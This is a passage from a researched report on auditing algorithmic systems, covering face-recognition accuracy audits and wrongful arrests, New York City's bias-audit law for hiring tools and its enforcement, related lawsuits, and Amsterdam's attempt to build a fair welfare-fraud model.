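The researchers followed a routine from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw warns the maker privately before publishing. In December 2017 they sent the three companies the results with the company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results with the names included in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after the private warning, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190 days.

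*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) reports a repeat of the test in August 2018. Microsoft's error rate for darker women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to about 4%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. The paper also covers two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of darker women, and the product from Kairos, a smaller firm, mislabelled 22.5%. Neither product mislabelled any lighter men.

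This comparison suggests that naming a company made a difference but can't prove it. Nobody had run the test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. Better evidence is that IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates.

IBM's announcement also shows how much a result depends on the scoring rule. The company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women on its own version of the test, about a fifth of the rate the outsiders measured. It had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence.

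Several conditions helped publicity work without a legal duty. The audit named three competitors, so a company that did nothing risked comparison with one that had fixed its product. Journalists and customers could easily understand the measure. The companies also had a commercial reason to fix the problem, because better results for darker-skinned women raised overall accuracy. They would not have had that incentive if the remedy had been to abandon a profitable product.

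Publicity could not change every vendor's behavior or prevent every harm. In trying to fix the problem, IBM assembled a new collection of faces from photos on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without the consent of the people pictured. A product that guesses sex more accurately may also still misidentify people. But critics used the audit in a wider campaign against police use of the technology. In June 2020, during mass protests over racial injustice, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until a federal law regulated the technology. Because of the protests, it is hard to say how much the audit contributed to these decisions.

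### How accurate face recognition is now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long run tests that any developer can enter for free. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST's regular test of vendors began measuring differences between demographic groups only in 2019, after *Gender Shades* had drawn attention to them. For its 2019 report on these differences, NIST tested algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and found that many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

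A false match has different consequences in the two main uses of face recognition. Unlocking a phone involves a one-to-one comparison between the user's face and a stored image. Police trying to identify a stranger run a one-to-many search, which compares one photo with a whole database.

The leading search algorithms are now extremely good at finding a person who is in the database. Grother (2026), who leads this work at NIST, describes in his presentation *Face Recognition* how he added his own 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms ranked it first when he searched with other photos of himself, including one from 2014 in full profile. He holds that a leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the database if the photos are unaltered, reasonably clear and not too many years apart, with caveats for cases such as twins. The French vendor IDEMIA Public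 Security (2026) reports that it came first in NIST's mugshot searches, including the one against 12 million identities, and reached the top tier for fairness in false positives.

Differences between groups remain. For one algorithm at a fixed setting, Grother gives a false-match rate of about 1 in 24,000 between young men from Eastern Europe and about 1 in 1,550 between young men from West Africa. For one-to-many searches, he highlights a false-positive rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women, against roughly 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting or a badly placed camera can cause missed matches, but false matches occur even between excellent photos. Better cameras would therefore not remove the differences. One possible cause of the differences is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

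The chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. Suppose software compares a photo with *N* strangers, and each comparison gives a false match with probability *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. With a million strangers and an *f* of one in ten million, the chance is about 10%. For a group whose *f* is fifteen times higher, searched against a million people from the same group, it is about 78%. Some search algorithms do not compare the photo with each person separately, so NIST has to test them directly.

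This calculation assumes that the software reports only matches above a minimum score. In many police investigations, it instead returns a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores. If the culprit is not in the database, every candidate is innocent, so Grother puts the algorithm's false-alarm rate at 100%. Protecting innocent candidates then depends on the people who review the list, and he warns that people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces. A larger database can make their task harder because it is more likely to contain someone who closely resembles the culprit.

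### From a match to an arrest

Buolamwini and Gebru warned in 2018 that a confident but mistaken match from security footage could lead to a false accusation. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a shoplifting he did not commit. The ACLU's account of his lawsuit, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, describes the alleged failures behind the warrant. The table follows the case from the image to the arrest.

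| Step | What happened | Would an accuracy audit have covered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Police had a picture of the thief from a security camera | Only if the auditor tested images of similar quality |
| Candidate list | A search produced Williams's driving-licence photo as a possible match | Yes |
| Line-up | Police put his photo before a witness because of the match | No |
| Warrant | According to the lawsuit, the detective left out facts that the magistrate needed | No |
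| Arrest | Police arrested him without sound independent evidence | No |

The line-up added little independent evidence. Software had chosen Williams because he resembled the person in the picture, so a witness who picked him out might only be noticing the same resemblance. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls this a "rigged lineup" and traces every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit to it.

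The arrest could thus have happened even if the software had passed an audit. On this point the civil-rights objection is right about audits that measure only accuracy, but it has less force against audits of police work. An auditor who read a sample of warrant applications could have found those that relied on little more than a face-recognition match.

Accuracy still matters, because an algorithm that confuses Black faces more often than other faces can lead police to investigate more innocent Black people. All three people in Detroit's known cases were Black. But three cases in a majority-Black city are too few to separate the effect of the software's errors from that of police decisions about which crimes and suspects to pursue.

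Williams's arrest was one of several. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In one, Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the footage was not pregnant. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, from June 2026, reports more than a dozen. Neither figure gives an error rate, because nobody has a full count of police searches, and a suspect may never learn that police ran one.

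New cases continued through 2026. A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail sued over a match by police in North Dakota (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated lists of candidates as probable cause, the evidence US law requires for an arrest (McConvey, 2026, *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*). One Jacksonville arrest cost a 38-year-old father $45,000, and a court temporarily separated him from his daughter. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, also found that a police report still existed after a judge ordered the case expunged.

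### Remedies that reached the police

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The city did not admit liability. According to the ACLU of Michigan, police may no longer arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They need independent and reliable evidence against a suspect before they hold a line-up. Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must also tell defence lawyers when they have used face recognition.

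The settlement also requires an audit of every case since February 2017 in which Detroit police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. This audit examines the deployer's conduct, which neither *Gender Shades* nor NIST's tests could do. A federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

It is harder to establish whether the police have followed the rules. The ACLU of Michigan now describes Detroit's police as a leader in limiting abuse, but it represented Williams and helped to negotiate the rules it is praising. The case history *Williams v. City of Detroit* (Acker and O'Hara, 2023; last updated July 2024) stops at the settlement, so it gives no evidence of compliance. Detroit's earlier policy is a reason for caution. The police department adopted it after Williams's arrest and required three independent sign-offs, but officers still arrested Woodruff in 2023. The court's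 powers are the main safeguard that the earlier policy lacked.

A written rule also seems to have failed in Florence, Kentucky. Police policy there treats a face match only as a lead, yet Alain Vizcay Osorio alleges that a detective relied on one to have him arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which often shields US officials from paying damages. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true, but his ruling gives officers a personal reason to check a match.

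Federal regulators have also acted against a private user of face recognition, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company used the technology to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers and searched an 11-year-old girl. The regulators banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, citing, among other things, higher false-positive rates in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities. The difference in accuracy contributed to the ban because the regulators considered it together with the company's conduct and had the power to stop the use.

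### What outside auditors need

*Gender Shades* was possible because any software developer could buy access to the products. Buolamwini and Gebru used the products as ordinary customers would, which gave them black-box access and lowered the risk of breaking the companies' terms of service. An outsider cannot buy access to a police department's database, search settings or case files, and the public often does not know which systems an agency uses. Raji and colleagues point to a New York law that requires the city's police to disclose their surveillance technology, so auditors can at least learn which systems to examine.

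Auditors also need enough test data for the failure they are looking for. A set of 1,270 portraits was ample for finding that a product mislabels one woman in three, but it would be far too small to measure false matches between darker-skinned women. The set's 270 or so darker-skinned women form about 36,000 pairs, so even a test with no false matches could not rule out a false match rate of about 1 in 12,000. Even that rate would produce dozens of false matches in a search of a million similar faces.

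NIST can measure much lower rates because it holds millions of government images. It keeps the images secret so that developers can't tune their products to the test, and developers submit software without revealing how it works. Outsiders have to trust NIST's handling of the data, but the arrangement weakens the argument that trade secrets make independent testing impossible. Raji and colleagues found that established audit systems in other fields, such as finance and nursing-home inspection, all give auditors some access to confidential information. They consider the lack of such access the greatest weakness of AI auditing.

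Independent auditors face legal risks too. Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, subpoenaed civil-society groups that had scrutinised it, and Instagram threatened the German organisation AlgorithmWatch with legal action. A legal threat can stop a small organisation's work even if the company would lose in court. Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper helped to found the field, joined the ACLU and others in opposing the use of US anti-hacking law against researchers who collect data from websites automatically.

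Raji and colleagues propose a body to accredit auditors and oversee their work. Journalists, law firms and public-interest groups could seek accreditation, as well as academics. Professional standards would help define when an auditor is safe from liability. Auditors who sold a company's information to its competitors, or failed to keep it secure, could lose their accreditation. The proposal also covers how auditors are paid. In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors were more accurate when a central fund paid them than when the audited firm did.

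Finally, Raji and colleagues want a register of audit reports, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved applicants. Otherwise companies can quote audits selectively. Clearview AI, for example, advertised its product as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", as measured by a method it attributed to the ACLU. That claim did not address the legal challenges to how the company had collected photos of faces.

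## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Outsiders audited face recognition on their own initiative, but New York City made an audit a condition of using certain software. Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since 5 July 2023, applies to tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls it the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Before the law, vendors such as pymetrics and HireVue decided for themselves whether to commission an audit, what it would cover and who could read it.

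### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits the law to software that uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a simple output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, which means that the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds. An employer who weights a résumé score and an interview equally therefore falls outside the law, but one who gives the score 51% of the weight is covered.

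The law covers tools used in early screening as well as in the final choice. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. For the law to apply, the job must also be tied to an office in the city.

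An employer who uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must post a summary of the results in the jobs section of its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process if one is available, but no employer has to offer one, so a candidate who objects to the tool may be able to avoid it only by not applying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, overstates this requirement when it describes the notice as informing people of a right to opt out.

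The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a financial interest in either, or have helped build or use the tool. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

The law sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's penalty schedule lists the usual fines as $375 for the first violation, $1,350 for the second and $1,500 after that. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. The law gives job seekers no right to sue over a missing audit.

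The audit compares people by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't cover age or disability. It also has no passing score, and an employer whose results suggest discrimination doesn't have to fix the tool or stop using it. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different agency, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law.

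Some of these limits resulted from lobbying. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviews the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Vendors and hiring platforms found the law too broad. Civil-society groups wanted to delete the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but it stayed in the rules.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often.

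| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Group B | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.75 |

US employment regulators have long used a guideline called the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, they generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Group B's ratio of 0.75 is below this threshold, and the employer would have had to select six more people from the group to reach it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". An employer may be able to justify a ratio below 0.8, and can still be sued if the ratio is higher.

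The ratio also doesn't reflect how many people applied. If an employer selects four out of ten people from group A and three out of ten from group B, the ratio is again 0.75, but one more selection from group B would close the gap. If 10,000 people apply from each group and the employer selects 40% of group A and 36% of group B, the ratio is 0.9, which is closer to parity. Yet a gap of that size would almost never arise by chance, and the employer selects 400 fewer people from group B.

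For tools that give scores, the rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. But few employers use the median as their cutoff. Suppose a tool scores 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those come from group A, the interview rates are 16% for group A and 4% for group B, a ratio of 0.25. For this reason, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors report disparities at every point in the range of scores.

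The department's rules include a sample audit in which an invented employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratios are 0.58 for white applicants, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer who posted those results, gave the required notice and kept using the tool would have complied with Local Law 144.

### Pooled data, small groups and missing answers

Most employers license their hiring tools from vendors. The rules let an auditor combine the records of several employers who use the same tool, which can hide discrimination at each employer.

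| | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer X | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.4 |
| Employer Y | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.4 |
| Both together | 70 of 200 | 70 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each employer selects one group at less than half the rate of the other, yet both could post an audit of pooled data with a perfect score. An employer may rely on pooled data if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before. The rules set no minimum for how much of the data must come from that employer, and the companies in the pool need not have hired for the same kind of job.

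Pooling employers' data can also produce a gap between groups that no single employer has. Suppose one employer selects 10% of every group and receives 100 applications from group A and 400 from group B. Another selects 50% of every group and receives 400 applications from A and 100 from B. Each employer selects both groups at the same rate, but together they select 42% of group A and 18% of group B, a ratio of 0.43. A reader needs each employer's figures to tell whether a pooled gap reflects unequal selection rates at any employer.

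Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule is meant to avoid unreliable figures, but it is based on a group's share of the data, not its size. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor may omit a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough to give a reliable rate. In the culture-fit example, four people make up 2.4% of the applicants and must be included, although one person's score moves the group's rate by 25 percentage points. The summary must still give an omitted group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. Wright and colleagues found that the early reports omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

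Many applicants don't state their race or sex. The department forbids auditors to guess these from names or with software. They must leave such people out of the calculation and report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues show how much this can matter. If *x* applicants are of unknown group, a group's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

selected/(applied + *x*) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + *x*)/(applied + *x*)

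Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit also assumes that the employer rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the first table, the employer selected 90 of group B's 300 applicants. If there were also 100 unknown applicants, group B's true selection rate could be anything from 22.5% to 47.5%. If group A's rate stays at 40%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.56 or as high as 1.19, and at 1.19 group B's selection rate would be higher than group A's.

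Auditors could narrow this range by also reporting how many unknown applicants the employer selected. If the employer selected 35 out of 100, group B's rate must lie between 24.7% and 37.3%, and the ratio between 0.62 and 0.93. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report such figures, but the city does not require them to.

When an employer has too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined "statistically significant" or specified what the test data should look like, and some auditors have exploited this lack of guidance. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit based on scores from a random-number generator and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate, so neither could show how the tool treats real applicants.

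### Looking for the audits

Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for employers' bias audits as a job seeker might. The students had up to 30 minutes for each of 391 employers, which were randomly sampled, mainly from those that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The team then checked the students' findings and asked the employers for corrections.

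| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students often gave up after clicking through 17 or more pages, and some of what they found only stated that the company used no such tool. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers email to applicants after they apply.

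An employer with no audit on its website may not be breaking the law, so the study cannot support the conclusion that 95% of employers were. One employer might have people read every application, and another might use a ranking tool but give an interview equal weight, in which case the law doesn't apply. A third might let the tool decide and ignore the law. All three websites would look the same to a visitor. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations for a missing document, including that the employer has commissioned an audit and is keeping it private. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's enquiry, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Nobody outside those companies can check this, because it depends on how much weight managers give to a score.

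The researchers would therefore define the law's scope by what a tool does. Any system that turns job seekers' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however the employer uses the result, and the audits would go into a central collection. They acknowledge that this change would remove the reason the present test gives employers to rely less on automated scores.

Some employers stopped using AI hiring tools altogether even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it no longer used them for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because human recruiters also discriminate and no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for those recruiters' decisions.

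### The auditors' experience

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Most approved of the law's aims, but most also thought it ineffective. Their main practical problem was getting data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and has no obligation to share them with the auditor. Some vendors cited trade secrets, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access.

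The auditors had wide discretion over the data they did get. One auditor pointed out that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, despite the ban. One client had no records of applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half male. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, trace this discretion to the rules, which largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

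The interviewees also disagreed about what independence means. Some refused to advise the companies they audited, a restriction that financial auditors often face. Others sold advice alongside the audit, or argued that working closely with a client improved the data and therefore the audit. In a few early cases, another department of the employer did the audit, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that auditors may not work for the employer.

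The calculation the law prescribes is simple enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing company, Eticas.ai, built to do this. They still identify data reliability and the range of groups covered as problems for the law. Software can correctly calculate the ratio of two rates without detecting that they came from a selective sample.

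Groves and colleagues did find some benefits. Auditors reported that the law got clients to discuss and document how they used AI, sometimes for the first time. One described clients who at first insisted that they must have sent the wrong data and eventually accepted that their tool had a problem, though the law didn't require them to fix it.

### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the ACLU, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of the 500 largest US companies had posted an audit.

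In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Wright and colleagues had earlier found nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, but that result can't be compared directly with the 53% because it counts individual ratios rather than audits. An audit that covers every category in the city's rules has 23 ratios. If 9 in 386 are low and the ratios are independent, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

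Some low ratios also arise by chance. If a neutral tool gave everyone a 50% chance of selection and was applied to 14 groups of 20 people, it would typically select just under 70% of the group with the highest rate and just over 30% of the group with the lowest, for a ratio below 0.5. The law's formula makes such low ratios more likely because the comparison group is chosen after the results are in, which one of the interviewed auditors criticised as statistically unsound. A low ratio in a small group is a reason to investigate further, but the law does not require anyone to do so.

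Missing data can also make the tools look fairer than they are. Of the 116 audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and several lacked it for more people than they included. Among the impact ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate limits, 70% might have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. The figure fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that unknown applicants resembled the known ones.

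More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition because it compares each group's rate with the highest group's rate. Several employers had posted audits that seemed to contain the same underlying results. All of these audits came from DCI Consulting Group, and nearly all concerned HireVue tools. Pooled data from multiple employers may explain the overlap, but readers could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. One auditor gave "passed" marks even when demographic data was missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

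Employers have a motive to hold back bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 can help a rejected applicant or a regulator build a discrimination case, and the law doesn't protect a company that discloses one. A lawyer may well advise that a fine from the city is the smaller risk. Several auditors told researchers of clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, and Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. This is evidence that posted audits show better results than audits overall, though it doesn't show how much better.

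### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt describe the audit's method and the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement.

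The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Nobody has ruled on these potential violations, and one company could account for more than one, so the count is not a violation rate. But differences of interpretation probably don't explain the whole gap, because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

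The department's choice of companies also limited its review, because it took the names from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the ACLU. The review could find faulty audits, but not employers that used a covered tool without posting an audit.

For such employers the city relied on complaints. The state auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Routing every call correctly would still have produced few usable complaints, because the department asks for the name and type of the tool, which applicants are unlikely to know if their employer has given no notice.

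The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the state auditors had found. Wright and colleagues had believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power and has rarely used it.

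City politicians and officials have since paid more attention to AI at work. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. In September, the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog, published recommendations for AI governance in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). An October article in The Chief, a newspaper for the city's workforce, describes a shift from warnings to a more concrete strategy (*As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*).

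The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, reports more money and staff and tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement. Stronger enforcement could fix the weakness the Comptroller found, if some of it is directed at hiring tools. The law would still not set a pass mark for audits or require figures on age or disability.

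### What lawsuits have reached

Both of those omissions matter in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used Workday's software. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. Vendors may therefore be directly liable for discrimination, although Local Law 144 places no duty on them.

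In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other rejected applicants aged 40 or over can join. According to Workday's filings, 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software in the relevant period. The company denies that its tools discriminate and argues that its customers control their own hiring decisions. It described the 2025 ruling as a preliminary step based on allegations, not evidence. In October 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still listed the case among those testing whether vendors can face discrimination claims.

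A court can order a company to hand over documents and data, which the auditors in New York could not do when vendors turned them away. It can also award damages and require changes. But Mobley's case has gone on for more than three years without a finding on whether the software discriminates, whereas auditors can report within months.

In March 2025 the ACLU filed a complaint against HireVue and Intuit, a maker of financial software, over a harm that selection rates would be unlikely to reveal. It filed the complaint with Colorado's civil-rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and sought a promotion. According to the ACLU, she had to take a HireVue video interview and was refused the human captioner she asked for, and Intuit then turned her down with feedback that included advice to practise "active listening". Refusing a captioner in a case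 like this affects one person, and the legal question is whether the employer met her needs.

Intuit called the allegations meritless and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants. HireVue said the complaint was mistaken about the technology because Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in the interview. An applicant on camera has no way of knowing whether one is being used. If HireVue is right, the dispute is about captions and the conduct of an interview, and a bias audit of HireVue's algorithms would not have addressed it.

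Another lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns whether a company that scores job applicants must give them the disclosures that federal law requires for consumer reports such as credit checks. That law lets people see what a report contains about them and dispute errors. If it applies, rejected applicants could challenge their own scores, whereas New York's audits provide only group averages.

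The federal government has become less likely to act on those averages. Mills reports on a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on disparate impact, the kind of group difference an impact ratio measures, contradicts the main US law against employment discrimination. Local Law 144 leaves the consequences of a bad result to other laws, so if federal agencies enforced those laws less, more of the enforcement would be left to private plaintiffs and to state and city agencies.

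## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: tested for bias and still abandoned

Smart Check was Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The team that built it knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct its bias, whereas an employer in New York can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. After years of tests, the city tried the model on real applicants in 2023 and abandoned it that November. The non-profit Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review story, follows the people involved, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the data.

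### The scandals behind the project

The Dutch government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits, which became public in 2019. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Amnesty International found that the risk model included whether a parent had Dutch citizenship (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

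Cities had similar problems. Rotterdam suspended a welfare-fraud model that Lighthouse had found to be biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. The city admitted it had never tested for such bias. Amsterdam had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. When its officials began designing Smart Check in 2019, they wanted to show that a city could do better.

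### What the model predicted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The Smart Check model was meant to take over the first screening from caseworkers, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Officials projected that it would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

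The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a broader category than fraud because it included honest mistakes. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that is fairly easy to inspect. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an employee, who checked whether it needed investigating.

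The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it learned from the judgments of earlier staff, which the city admitted were partly subjective. The data also covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas the city's ordinary process flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

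Officials wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly across groups, so they compared the number of people wrongly flagged in each group with the size of the whole group. The table shows Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
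| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. As in the dispute over COMPAS, the measures conflict because the underlying rates differ between the groups. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of applicants who did not need investigating, which was 53% of the Dutch group and 40% of the non-Dutch group.

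The city's measure also has a weakness. If the designers had equalized the groups by cutting the non-Dutch figure in the second row to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position. The city had considered the measure in the last row but rejected it as too concerned with the model's efficiency and too little with its effect on vulnerable groups.

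### The first version and its correction

Before deploying the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Wrongful flags were about 30% more likely for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, almost twice as likely for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one, and 14% more likely for men than for women.

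The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias to the model, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. An audit of the model alone would not have shown that the existing process was biased too.

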